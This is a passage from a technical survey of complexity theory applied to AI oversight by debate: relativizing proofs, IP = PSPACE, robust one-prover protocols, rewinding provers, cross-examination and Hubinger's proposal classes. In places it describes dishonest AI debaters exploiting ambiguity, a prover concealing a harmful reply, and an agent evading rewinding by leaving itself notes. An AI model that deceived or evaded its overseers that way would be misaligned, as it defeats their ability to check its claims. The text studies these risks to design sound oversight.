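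An oracle $\mathcal{O}$ can stand for the reviewer, with $\mathcal{O}(i)=1$ if reply $i$ is harmful and $\mathcal{O}(i)=0$ if acceptable. We don't know in advance what patterns a person's answers follow, so a theorem about such debates should hold for every $\mathcal{O}$. A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is.

Most proofs in complexity theory relativise, because they simulate a computation step by step and a question to an oracle is one more step. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, recounts how Baker, Gill and Solovay built one oracle with which P = NP and another with which P ≠ NP in 1975, so no proof that relativises can settle P versus NP. He also warns that even basic theorems about PSPACE fail if a machine with polynomial memory may write exponentially long questions to the oracle,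 so the question has to count towards the memory limit.

Russell and Sundaram (1993) state in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* that, under that rule, the theorem that debate decides exactly PSPACE relativises. Repeated halving narrows the dispute to one step, and if that step is a question to the reviewer, the judge asks the question.

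The results about how little a judge must read are less robust, because the judge has to read a question before asking it. In the single-step check, the judge must read $m+1$ values instead of three for a gate that puts an $m$-bit question to the reviewer. Russell and Sundaram prove that if the oracle is random, a judge who may read only $n^k$ bits of the debate, for some fixed $k$, cannot even decide every problem in NP. Their counterexample is the problem of whether the oracle singles out any string of length $n^{2k}$, which is too long for this judge to read. The 1995 theorem of Condon and colleagues, in which the judge reads a fixed number of bits, therefore does not relativise.

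### How a lone prover can prove a "no"

A judge who tosses coins needs only one debater when there is no oracle. The class IP consists of the questions that a single untrusted prover can settle for such a judge, and by the theorem IP = PSPACE, these are exactly the questions that debate can decide.

The simplest case already covers coNP. Bob wants to prove that a formula with $n$ variables has no satisfying assignment. As in Williams's method, the judge turns the formula into a polynomial $P$ that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others, and calculates modulo a prime $p$ larger than $2^n$. Bob's claim becomes

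$$\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}}P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0.$$

The judge cannot add up $2^n$ terms, so the two of them remove one variable at a time:

1. Bob sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which he says is the sum of $P(X,x_2,\dots,x_n)$ over all settings of the other variables.
2. The judge checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=0$, picks a random number $r_1$ below $p$ and sends it to Bob.
3. Bob now has to show that the remaining sum, with $x_1$ fixed at $r_1$, equals $g_1(r_1)$. They treat $x_2$ in the same way, and so on.
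4. After $n$ rounds, the judge calculates $P(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ alone and compares it with the value that Bob's last polynomial gives.

If Bob's claim is true, he can send the correct polynomials and pass every check. If it is false, the correct $g_1$ would fail the check in step 2, so he has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so his is almost certainly wrong at $r_1$. He then has to defend another false claim, with one fewer variable. His chance of escaping detection is at most $nd/p$.

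Take the formula "$a$ and $b$", for which $P(a,b)=ab$, and let $p=101$. One assignment satisfies it, but Bob says that none does. The correct first polynomial is $X$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 rather than the 0 he claimed, so he sends the zero polynomial. The judge draws 37. Bob must now show that $P(37,0)+P(37,1)=0$, although the sum is actually 37. He sends the zero polynomial again, and the judge draws 58. Bob's polynomial gives 0 at 58, but $P(37,58)=37\times 58=2146$, which leaves remainder 25 on division by 101, so the judge rejects.

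To extend the method to PSPACE, one replaces each "for all" with a product $uv$ of two values, and each "there exists" with $1-(1-u)(1-v)$. These operations raise the degree quickly, so extra rounds lower it by replacing powers such as $x^2$ with $x$, which doesn't change the value when $x$ is 0 or 1.

This would let Bob alone convince the engineer's computer in polynomial time that a program does not leak passwords, even though nobody knows a general short certificate that a program is safe. The engineer would not have to trust Bob or assume that an opponent would have caught a false claim. Bob, however, would have to compute sums with exponentially many terms.

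### Where the method breaks

In step 4 the judge evaluates the polynomial at numbers such as 37 and 58, where the original formula has no meaning. This causes no problem for ordinary logical operations, since "and" becomes multiplication and any two numbers can be multiplied. But the formula may contain the term $\mathcal{O}(x_1,\dots,x_{30})$, the reviewer's verdict on the reply numbered $x_1\dots x_{30}$ in binary. The judge would then have to ask about a reply whose first binary digit is 37, and no such reply exists.

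One can extend the verdicts to a polynomial that is defined everywhere:

$$\hat{\mathcal{O}}(r)=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^{30}}\mathcal{O}(b)\prod_{i=1}^{30}\big(r_ib_i+(1-r_i)(1-b_i)\big).$$

If $r$ consists of 0s and 1s, all but one of the products are zero and $\hat{\mathcal{O}}(r)$ is a single verdict. At a typical random point none of them is zero, so the judge would need all $2^{30}$ verdicts to calculate the value. Bob could supply a value, but the judge would have no way to check it. Fortnow argues that this use of algebra is why the theorem does not relativise, and supports this by proving that IP = PSPACE holds for oracles of any complexity that come with an algebraic extension of this kind.

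### One harmful reply in a billion

A different method might avoid the obstacle, so we need an argument that covers all methods. Suppose the judge can submit 1,000 replies to the reviewer.

If one reply is harmful, Alice can prove it by naming the reply, and the judge needs a single query. Now suppose that Bob is alone and says that no reply is harmful. If he is right, a useful protocol must let him convince the judge with probability at least $2/3$. Change one verdict, chosen at random, from acceptable to harmful. Bob knows about the change but says exactly what he would have said without it. The judge sees no difference unless one of the 1,000 queries hits the changed reply, which happens with probability

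$$\frac{1{,}000}{2^{30}}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The judge accepts Bob's false claim almost as often as the true one. Questioning Bob for longer or more cleverly does not help, because he can answer every question as though the harmful reply did not exist. To reduce Bob's chance of success to $1/3$, the judge would need about 358 million verdicts, which would take a reviewer about 680 years at one verdict a minute without stopping.

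Alice solves the problem by naming the harmful reply. If she names none, the judge rules "no" by default. This works like the short leak protocol, with a reviewer in place of the test run. In the leak protocol, however, Bob alone could in principle prove that the program is safe, whereas here he cannot prove that the replies are safe.

For some questions, a single prover can't prove either answer. Suppose the company asks whether the number of harmful replies is odd. Changing any one verdict reverses the answer, so the argument about the hidden change applies to both answers. Two debaters can still settle the question by repeatedly halving the list. After 30 rounds, the judge asks the reviewer about the one remaining reply.

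### The theorems of 1988 and 1992

The example concerns a judge with 1,000 queries and a list of fixed length. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructed a single oracle for which some question in coNP has no interactive proof. One can build such an oracle by listing all polynomial-time judges and defeating them one at a time, each at a new and much greater input length. At that length, the oracle starts with no exceptions. If no prover can convince the judge that there are none, the judge already fails. Otherwise, one adds an exception where the judge hardly ever looks, and the judge accepts the claim even though it is now false.

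After finding the oracle in 1986, Sipser and Fortnow conjectured that coNP contains questions without interactive proofs even when there is no oracle. In 1989 Noam Nisan found a multi-prover proof system for satisfiability. Carsten Lund, Fortnow himself and Howard Karloff studied Nisan's proof and reduced the number of provers to one, which disproved the conjecture and gave the method described above. Adi Shamir then extended the method to PSPACE.

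Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that a typical oracle defeats every judge, as a purpose-built one does. If a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers, then with probability 1 some question in coNP has no interactive proof relative to that oracle. The result therefore doesn't depend on a contrived oracle, which might seem to have little bearing on human reviewers.

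If a reviewer judged replies by tossing coins, about half would be called harmful and Alice could find one immediately, so their proof needs a new question. They divide the replies into groups and ask whether any group is entirely harmful. With $2^{30}$ groups of 30 replies each, a given group is entirely harmful with probability $2^{-30}$, so there is one such group on average. The probability of having no such group is about 37 per cent, as is the probability of having exactly one. Changing the judgements in a single group turns the first case into the second, and a judge who makes few queries will rarely notice the change.

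Chang and colleagues deduce that any given judge is wrong on more than a third of random oracles at each large enough input length. Its chance of being right at $k$ widely spaced lengths is therefore at most $(2/3)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Since there are only countably many possible judges, the probability that any of them succeeds at every length is also zero.

They also found a version of the theorem that relativises. If the judge only has to accept true claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below one half, however small the difference, then a single prover reaches exactly PSPACE with every oracle. The protocol is the halving debate with a coin flip in place of the opponent. A false claim has at least one false half, so each coin flip selects a false half with probability at least 1/2. Over 30 rounds, the judge catches a lie with probability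 at least $2^{-30}$.

Bob's 30 informed choices raise the chance of exposing a false claim about the billion replies from as little as one in a billion to certainty. A judge with only the coin would need about a billion repetitions to get the same assurance. Russell and Sundaram find the same gap in general. For every oracle, and with the usual error bounds, a debate against an opponent who moves at random decides exactly what a single prover can prove.

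### Must results about AI safety relativise?

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving works, has made this a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote as "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". On this view, the theorem about debate applies directly to human judgement, while IP = PSPACE offers little help.

Irving applies the rule only to messy questions, where the judge is a person or something like one. When a computer can check answers against an exact specification, algebraic methods can still be used. Chen and colleagues give the example of self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser and others train to accompany each answer with an interactive proof that it is correct. Irving also concedes that the rule lacks a precise definition of a non-relativising result, and would welcome a counterexample, since methods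 that break the rule tend to be stronger. Finally, Irving grants that a result that relativises may still be useless, because giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition but assumes that the AI systems have no such limits.

In AI safety the oracle stands for a reviewer who actually exists, so the rule requires no inference about computation without oracles. An objection that complexity theorists might raise therefore does not apply. They had used oracles as evidence about computation without them, and the *random oracle hypothesis* held that whatever is true for almost all oracles is true without one. IP = PSPACE refuted that hypothesis, and Fortnow advises against drawing any conclusions about ordinary computation from random oracles.

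A more serious weakness is that the impossibility theorems cover every oracle, including random and hostile ones, whereas real reviewers tend to judge similar replies alike. If the harmful replies came in large clusters, for instance, 1,000 random queries might well find one. A protocol that assumes some regularity could therefore do better than the theorems suggest, provided the assumption is true of the people and questions involved.

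### One prover, if no small set of answers decides the result

Chen, Kalai and Xi took this route in July 2026, looking for one-prover protocols that work for any oracle under an added assumption about the computation. They consider computations that the prover can carry out in full, such as one that uses a million verdicts, while the judge wants to confirm the result with far fewer. They start from a 2025 theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such proof system can handle every computation with an oracle. For example, if the computation determines whether the number of harmful verdicts in a million is odd, one wrong verdict reverses the result, so the judge has to check them all.

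Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same when up to $\varepsilon\ell$ of its $\ell$ questions are answered wrongly. The definition also covers computations in which a wrong answer changes the questions that follow. A majority vote in which 80 per cent of the answers support the result is robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.3.

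The protocol with the simplest argument uses cryptography:

1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list. No feasible computation can find a second list with the same fingerprint, so the prover can't change the list later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed result if the answers on the list are right. This step needs no queries, because it takes the answers as written.
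3. The judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ places on the list at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers must be wrong, because fewer errors could not have changed the output. The judge misses all of them with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 0.14.$$

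For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this takes 200 queries, whether the computation involved a million verdicts or a billion. With 600 queries the probability falls to about 0.25%.

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against a prover with unlimited computing power. In the table, $d$ is the number of stages of questions, where the questions in each stage may depend on earlier answers. In the first two rows, the judge accepts a false result with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}$. The query counts omit constant factors and, in the second row, logarithmic factors.

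| Assumption | Cheating prover's computing power | Queries to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, all questions fixed in advance | unlimited | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ |
| ε-robust, $d$ stages of questions | unlimited | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ |
| ε-robust, any order of questions | polynomial time | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| low-degree oracle | polynomial time | 1 |

A prover who lies in an early stage can make a different set of later questions look correct. To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each stage at the start, which leaves at most one list that is both nearly right and consistent with its checksum. These protocols reduce the number of queries to the reviewer, but the judge's computer still does work that grows with $\varepsilon\ell$.

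A *low-degree oracle* gives answers that follow a polynomial of low degree. The judge may ask for the polynomial's value at any number, which removes the obstacle that made the algebraic method fail. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers, and the judge compares them at a single random point. A person could not answer a query at such a point, because it does not correspond to any actual case. The assumption suits a database better, because its owner can extend the entries to a low-degree polynomial and compute its value there. Chen and colleagues regard this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict.

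Robustness is the more plausible assumption about human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest making computations robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This is persuasive for questions about averages, such as whether customers are mostly well served.

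Robust computations exclude the search for a single harmful reply, which is the kind of question where a debate opponent is most valuable. If all the replies are acceptable, changing one verdict changes the answer to "is any reply harmful?", so the computation tolerates no errors. Asking five people about each reply protects the result against one or two mistaken reviewers, but three wrong answers about the same reply, out of more than five billion answers, would still reverse it. The judge would need billions of queries to look for them.

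The judge must also know which computation is supposed to produce the answer. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe as a computation.

### Rewinding the prover

A company that checks its own AI system can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the system will have no memory of the first. A judge normally cannot do this to a prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) builds a proof system on this ability.

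The prover again works out a full record of the computation, in an error-correcting code, but keeps it instead of sending it or a fingerprint of it. To read an entry, the judge restores the prover to the moment just after it fixed the record and asks for that entry alone. The answer can't depend on what else the judge has asked, so the prover does no better than if it had written the record down in advance. Rewinding the prover replaces the cryptography, much as questioning separate copies of a debater would.

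The judge then checks two things. A few entries of the encoded record show, with high probability, that the computation follows correctly from the listed answers. A random sample of the listed answers goes to the oracle, as in the earlier protocol. For an ε-robust computation with $S$ gates, $n$ input bits and $m$ output bits, whose questions to the oracle are short, Guan and colleagues prove that:

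- an honest prover always convinces the judge, and a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most $1/3$, even with unlimited computing power;
- the judge makes about $1.8/\varepsilon$ queries to the oracle, or 180 for $\varepsilon=0.01$;
- after reading the circuit once in advance, the judge needs time roughly proportional to $n+m+1/\varepsilon$, which does not grow with the length of the computation except through logarithmic factors;
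- the prover's work is proportional to $n+m+S$, plus a term of about $1/\varepsilon$.

Running the protocol $k$ times reduces the chance of a successful lie to $3^{-k}$. The July protocols either rely on cryptography or leave the judge with work that grows with the computation. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should rely on cryptographic assumptions, because AI is subjecting them to increasing scrutiny. They cite the October 2026 results on the exponential time hypothesis, and an algorithm that, assuming those results, solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in less than exponential time. The security of much internet traffic relies on that problem being hard.

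Guan and colleagues tested the method on 50 images of handwritten digits, with a small classifier in the role of the human. The classifier guesses the digit from six bright pixels of an image and is right 59.4 per cent of the time. For each image, a computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and determines whether more than half of its guesses are, say, a 5. The number of guesses ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$, about 67 million. At every size, the median number of queries the judge needed was between 74 and 80, with less than one chance in $2^{40}$ of accepting a false result. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

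The theorem predicts the flat query count, because the robustness of these computations hardly changed with size. Guan and colleagues had also chosen images whose smallest computation was already robust. They acknowledge that for a plain majority vote, the judge could have sampled about 80 guesses instead of using a prover. The experiment therefore shows that the software runs with reasonable resources, but not that realistic oversight tasks are robust or that they need this protocol.

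The guarantee also fails if the prover has any storage that the judge does not rewind. If a model only produces text on the company's own machines, all of its storage can be rewound. An agent that writes files, sends messages or browses the web could leave itself a note about earlier questions, unless the company also restores everything the agent can change.

Rewinding does not remove the need for robustness. If the company wants to know whether any of its $2^{30}$ replies is harmful, the bound on the number of queries in Guan and colleagues' theorem rises to $2^{30}$, because a single verdict can decide the answer. A lone prover can help the company confirm what is true of most replies, but to confirm that none is harmful without reading them all, the company needs an opponent who would find a harmful one if it existed.

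## Cross-examination and commitments too long to read: NEXP and beyond

Cross-examination, which Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI described in 2020, lets a debater defend a commitment far too long to write down, while the judge looks up only a few entries. It does this by restoring the debater to an earlier state, so that it can't adapt its answers, and by letting an opponent point to the one answer that matters.

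### A word with two meanings

The idea came from debates between people. In an example adapted from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, adding the two counts is valid, but the second count is wrong because 7 is the only prime left. The debater can switch to whichever meaning avoids the latest objection.

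In the team's debates about physics, ambiguity was harder to expose. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases and the water spills over. In this argument, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air bubble and sometimes did not. Because an argument could have at most 250 characters, honest debaters also had to use ambiguous phrases, so the judge could not simply rule against anyone who used them.

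The same difficulty keeps the halving debate within PSPACE. Alice has to write out the computer's memory at the midpoint. If the memory is exponentially large, she can only describe it, and many states may fit her description. Some may be reachable from the starting state and others lead to the final state she claims, although none does both. Bob cannot tell which half to dispute until he knows which state she means.

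Under the 2020 rules, a debater may question a copy of the opponent instead of making an argument. The copy knows only what the opponent knew when it finished the statement being questioned, so it cannot tailor its answer to later objections. The debater can question roughly ten fresh copies and choose which answer to show the judge.

In the debate about primes, the honest debater asks the copies whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If they say yes, the honest debater attacks the total. If they say no, it attacks the second count. If they disagree, it shows the judge both answers.

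### A policy with a trillion entries

Suppose a company must approve or refuse every possible request of $n$ bits. Its rule book is a short program that takes a number $i$ and prints rule $i$. Each rule lists three verdicts, and the company must give at least one of them, as in "approve request 12, refuse request 907 or refuse request 4,001". The company asks whether any policy, meaning a verdict on each of the $2^n$ requests, satisfies all the rules. For $n=40$, a policy has about 1.1 trillion entries, and there may be up to $2^{123}$ rules, since each rule consists of three 40-bit requests and a verdict on each.

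This is the satisfiability problem for an exponentially large formula that a small circuit describes. If $A(v)$ is the verdict on request $v$, the answer is "yes" exactly when

$$\exists A:\{0,1\}^n\to\{0,1\}\;\;\forall i\;\;\text{rule } i \text{ holds under } A.$$

The patch question has the same form, but a patch is short enough for Alice to write down.

Alice cannot simply supply the verdicts that the judge needs. Suppose Bob names a rule, Alice states its three verdicts, and the judge checks them. Because Alice sees the rule before she answers, she can choose verdicts that satisfy whichever rule Bob names, even if no policy obeys all the rules.

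With copies, the debate works as follows:

1. Alice claims that a policy exists, and the judge saves her state.
2. Bob questions as many copies of her as he likes, then names a rule.
3. The judge runs the rule book to find the rule's three requests. For each request, the judge asks $k$ fresh copies for a verdict, telling them nothing but the number of that request.
4. Bob wins if the copies disagree about any request or if their verdicts break the rule. Otherwise Alice wins.

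If a policy exists, Alice can choose one in advance, for example the first in numerical order. Every copy will then answer from it, so no rule that Bob names can defeat her.

If no policy exists and Alice's copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers form a complete table of verdicts, which must break some rule. Bob reads the whole table by asking about every request, then names a rule it breaks.

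Alice might instead let each copy toss coins. Let $A(v)$ be the verdict that a copy is more likely to give on request $v$. This table also breaks some rule, and Bob names it. To survive, Alice needs all $k$ copies to give the less likely verdict on at least one of the rule's three requests, so her chance of winning is at most

$$3\cdot 2^{-k}.$$

For $k=10$ this is about 0.3 per cent, and the judge has read 30 verdicts about a table with a trillion entries. Bob can estimate the table by asking each question many times. He may misjudge a verdict whose probability is close to one half, but that barely changes the bound.

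*NEXP* is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates of at most exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. The policy question is in NEXP, with the policy as the certificate. The question is also NEXP-complete. One can translate an exponentially long check into clauses in the same way as a run of the leaking program. The resulting formula is enormous but regular, since each clause concerns a few neighbouring bits of memory at consecutive steps. A small circuit can therefore compute clause $i$ from $i$. This means that cross-examining Alice lets the judge settle every question in NEXP.

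This kind of debate can settle only problems in NEXP. A table of Alice's replies to every possible question has exponential length, and an exponential-time check can try every sequence of moves by Bob against it, so the table is a certificate for a "yes" answer.

### How Bob knows what Alice would answer

Bob may have to question $2^n$ copies. Barnes and colleagues avoid this by assuming the debaters are copies of each other, so that each knows how the other would answer. A commenter objected that two identical debaters defending different positions would rationally spend their time on their own positions. The reply was that both could be outputs of one model that shares its internal calculations, though it was uncertain whether anything like this would work.

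Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed having people debate in pairs. Bob's partner leaves the room, then returns and answers a disputed question after seeing the debate only up to the relevant statement. Alice's partner reads the two answers, and Alice's side wins if her partner can tell which one is Bob's. The team had not tested this version. A commenter pointed out that a side expecting to lose should always call for this test, because a random guess wins half the time.

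### Which side makes the commitment

In a debate with polynomially many turns, the designer can swap the debaters' roles without changing what the judge can settle, but with one long commitment the roles matter. The opposite question, whether every policy breaks a rule, belongs to *coNEXP*, the class of complements of questions in NEXP. The debater who says that some policy works must still commit to a table, but now argues for "no". If only the other debater could commit, that debater would need a table showing that no policy works, and nobody knows whether such a table always exists.

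Nobody has proved that NEXP and coNEXP differ. A proof would also show that NP ≠ coNP. Adding exponentially many blank characters to every question makes a certificate of exponential length only polynomially long compared with the padded question, so if NP equaled coNP, NEXP would equal coNEXP.

Complexity theorists had found the same dependence on sides 25 years before cross-examination. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied games in which a polynomial-time referee questions two opposing players, and asked what happens if a player forgets its earlier moves. A player that forgets each question before hearing the next is in the same position as a series of fresh copies. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys the results, and Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs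 with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, states the bounds for the case where both players forget:

| What the players know and remember | Questions the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see and remember everything | PSPACE |
| Both remember, but do not see all of the other's exchanges with the referee | EXP |
| Only the "yes" player forgets | NEXP |
| Only the "no" player forgets | coNEXP |
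| Both forget | at least $\mathrm{EXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, at most $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{EXP}}\cap\Pi_2^{\mathrm{EXP}}$ |

$\mathrm{EXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ contains the problems that an exponential-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle that accepts exponentially long queries. One such query can decide any problem in $\mathrm{NEXP}$ or $\mathrm{coNEXP}$. $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm{EXP}}$ and $\Pi_2^{\mathrm{EXP}}$ are the exponential-time versions of $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ and $\Pi_2\mathrm{P}$. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor left open where the class lies between these bounds, and Gutoski still gave them in a 2013 revision.

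The lower bound can be understood by enlarging Russell and Sundaram's protocol, in which both debaters write out all the oracle's answers. Each debater now commits to a record of the whole exponential-time computation, including the oracle's answers and a fully checked certificate for every "yes". They point the judge to the first place where their records differ. If they differ on an ordinary step, the judge recomputes it. If they differ on an oracle answer, the debater who said "no" must point to an error in the other's certificate. In both cases, the debater with the correct record wins.

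Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination might produce games without an equilibrium, because a debater has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent. In their example, two pairs play rock-paper-scissors, and all four players are identical. Partners who play different moves lose, and they cannot coordinate in secret. Choosing at random risks a mismatch, so the best reply to any opponent is a fixed move, but every fixed move loses to another. In the 1995 games, each player avoids this problem by choosing a complete plan at random beforehand and following it, no matter what else the player forgets. To do the same, copies of an AI system would need a shared random number that the opponent cannot see. The policy debate does not require a secret random number, because the debater who is right has a strategy that wins even if the opponent knows it.

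### Provers on the same side

Two provers can also reach NEXP when neither opposes the other. The class *MIP* contains the problems that a randomised judge can settle by questioning several provers who all want the judge to accept. The provers can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate once the questioning begins. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP in 1991.

The second prover makes it risky for the first to adapt its verdicts to the rule being checked. Suppose the judge picks a rule, asks the first prover for all three verdicts and asks the second for one of them, chosen at random. The second prover does not know which rule the judge is checking, so its answers form a fixed policy. If that policy breaks the rule, the first prover must contradict it on at least one of the three requests to satisfy the rule, and the judge notices the contradiction with probability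 at least $1/3$.

However, the judge does not know which rule to pick, and if the policy breaks only one rule in $2^{123}$, a random choice will almost never find the violation. The 1991 proof avoids this problem by making the provers extend the policy to a low-degree polynomial, which spreads the effect of a single error over most of the polynomial's values. Like the proof of IP = PSPACE, it does not relativise, because a human reviewer cannot give a verdict at the polynomial's extra points.

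A cleverer proof could not avoid this difficulty, because the argument about one harmful reply among a billion works for any number of cooperating provers. They can all answer as though that reply did not exist. An exponential-time algorithm could ask the reviewer about every reply, so with a suitable oracle NEXP contains problems that MIP does not. In the policy debate, Bob names the broken rule, so the judge doesn't need the polynomial. That argument relativises, provided the questions to the oracle are short enough for the judge to ask.

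Paying the provers can remove the dependence on sides without adding an opponent. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) shows that provers who cooperate to maximise their total pay can settle all questions in both NEXP and coNEXP. This makes them more powerful than the provers in MIP if NEXP and coNEXP differ, which the paper describes as widely believed. Suppose the provers earn half a euro for saying "no". If they say "yes", they must go through the MIP protocol, and they earn one euro if the judge accepts and lose one if the judge rejects. When "yes" is true, they can earn the full euro. When it is false, the judge accepts with probability at most $1/3$, so claiming "yes" loses them at least a third of a euro on average. "No" is the default ruling here, and the judge believes it because the provers would have earned more from a true "yes".

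### Certificates of any finite length

Removing the limit on certificate length gives *RE*, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a finite certificate that an algorithm can check. The standard example is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program ever stops. If it stops, a complete record of its run proves it. If it runs forever, no finite part of the run proves that, although another proof may exist, for instance when the program is an obvious loop.

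For the halting problem, the asymmetry between "yes" and "no" is a theorem. If every program that never halts had a finite certificate proving it, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by going through all finite strings in order until it found a certificate for either answer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the problem. If one could, it would be possible to write a program that uses the algorithm to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite.

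The search through all strings also shows that any question with finite certificates for both answers belongs to *R*, the class of questions that some algorithm always answers correctly, with no limit on time. So R = RE ∩ coRE, and RE ≠ coRE. Nobody knows whether the polynomial versions, P = NP ∩ coNP and NP ≠ coNP, are true.

#### Entangled provers

*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) proved that cooperating provers can reach RE if they share entangled quantum particles, whose measurements can correlate in ways that no prior agreement could produce. The proof turns any program into a game. If the program halts, the provers can win with certainty, or as close to it as they like. If it never halts, they win at most half the time. The provers can therefore prove to the judge only that a program halts. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021), a guide to a problem in pure mathematics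 that the theorem also solved, overstates this by saying that they can convince the judge "whether or not" a program halts.

*MIPco=coRE* (Lin, 2025) shows that what the provers can prove depends on how entanglement is modelled. In the model behind the 2020 theorem, each prover measures a separate part of a quantum system. An algorithm can search through strategies until it finds one that wins more than half the time, which confirms a "yes" in finite time. In a more general model, both provers measure the same system, but the order of their measurements makes no difference. An algorithm can then compute smaller and smaller upper bounds on the provers' chance of winning until one falls below 1, which confirms a "no". This second model gives exactly coRE, so the provers can prove that a program never halts.

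Both proofs use low-degree polynomials and fail to relativise, and entanglement does not help with the harmful reply either.

#### Pointers

A *pointer* is a short reference to a text that may be too long to read and may contain further pointers. Irving describes a debate with pointers that reaches RE and does relativise. To argue that a program halts, Alice commits to a finite table in which each row holds the computer's memory one step after the row above, and the last row is a halted state. Each entry depends only on a few neighbouring entries in the row above, so if the table is wrong, Bob can point to a wrong entry and the judge can check it. The row number might have too many digits for the judge to read, so the judge follows pointers from one entry to its neighbours. If the program never halts, every finite table that ends in a halted state contains an error, and Alice loses. Irving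 does not expect anyone to build this, because no computer has unlimited memory.

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* also uses pointers, but names the smaller class R. There, a person works out one step of a computation and asks an AI model what the result will be from the new state. The person trains the model to give the same answer from each state as from the next. If the computation halts, the model's answer about the last state must be right, and so must its answers about all earlier states. If it never halts, the model can answer "accept" for every state or "reject" for every state without contradicting itself. Hubinger therefore considers only programs known to halt. Irving's debate can cover the others because, by another default ruling, Alice loses if she has no finite table.

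### Hubinger's list

Hubinger classifies several other ways of supervising AI systems. The table includes a correction that Hubinger published six days after the original list.

| Proposal | What the AI system learns to do | Class it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Copy a person | P |
| Debate | Win arguments before a person | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification | Copy a person who can consult the system | EXP |
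| Approval-based amplification | Give answers that such a person approves | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | Satisfy a learned model of the judgement of a person who has AI help | EXP |
| Market making | Predict a person's conclusion while another system looks for arguments that would change it | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Win arguments while its copies answer questions | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification or market making with pointers | As above, with references to texts of any length | R |

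The original list put the two forms of amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE. In the earlier proof, each question to the model contained the computer's entire memory, so the memory had to be short. In the corrected proof, the person asks only about one part of the memory at one step, and works out the answer from a few of the model's answers about the previous step. A step number in an exponentially long computation has only polynomially many digits, so every question is short enough to read.

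The model's answers again form an exponentially long table, but the first row and the rules of the computation determine every entry. In a NEXP debate, the table also contains something Alice can choose freely, such as the company's policy.

Every entry in Hubinger's list is a lower bound that assumes optimal play, so the list does not rank the proposals. For ordinary debate, PSPACE is also the upper bound. For cross-examination, NEXP is probably too low. NEXP is the class of problems the judge can settle by questioning copies of the "yes" side alone, but the 2020 rules let each debater question the other's copies, which is enough for the protocol that reaches $\mathrm{EXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$.

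## Debaters with limited computing power: flaws that exist but cannot be found

The theorems showing that debate can decide problems in PSPACE and NEXP assume optimal play, which may require exponential time, far more than real AI systems have. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if both debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

### Why efficient debaters reach only MA

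The letters stand for Merlin, a wizard who can produce any certificate that exists, and Arthur, a king who checks it in polynomial time with the help of coin tosses. A language $L$ belongs to *MA* if there are a polynomial $p$ and a randomised polynomial-time check $R$ such that, with $w$ ranging over strings of length at most $p(|x|)$,

$$x\in L \Rightarrow \exists w:\ \Pr[R(x,w)=1]>\tfrac23, \qquad x\notin L \Rightarrow \forall w:\ \Pr[R(x,w)=1]<\tfrac13.$$

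Without the coins, this would be the definition of NP.

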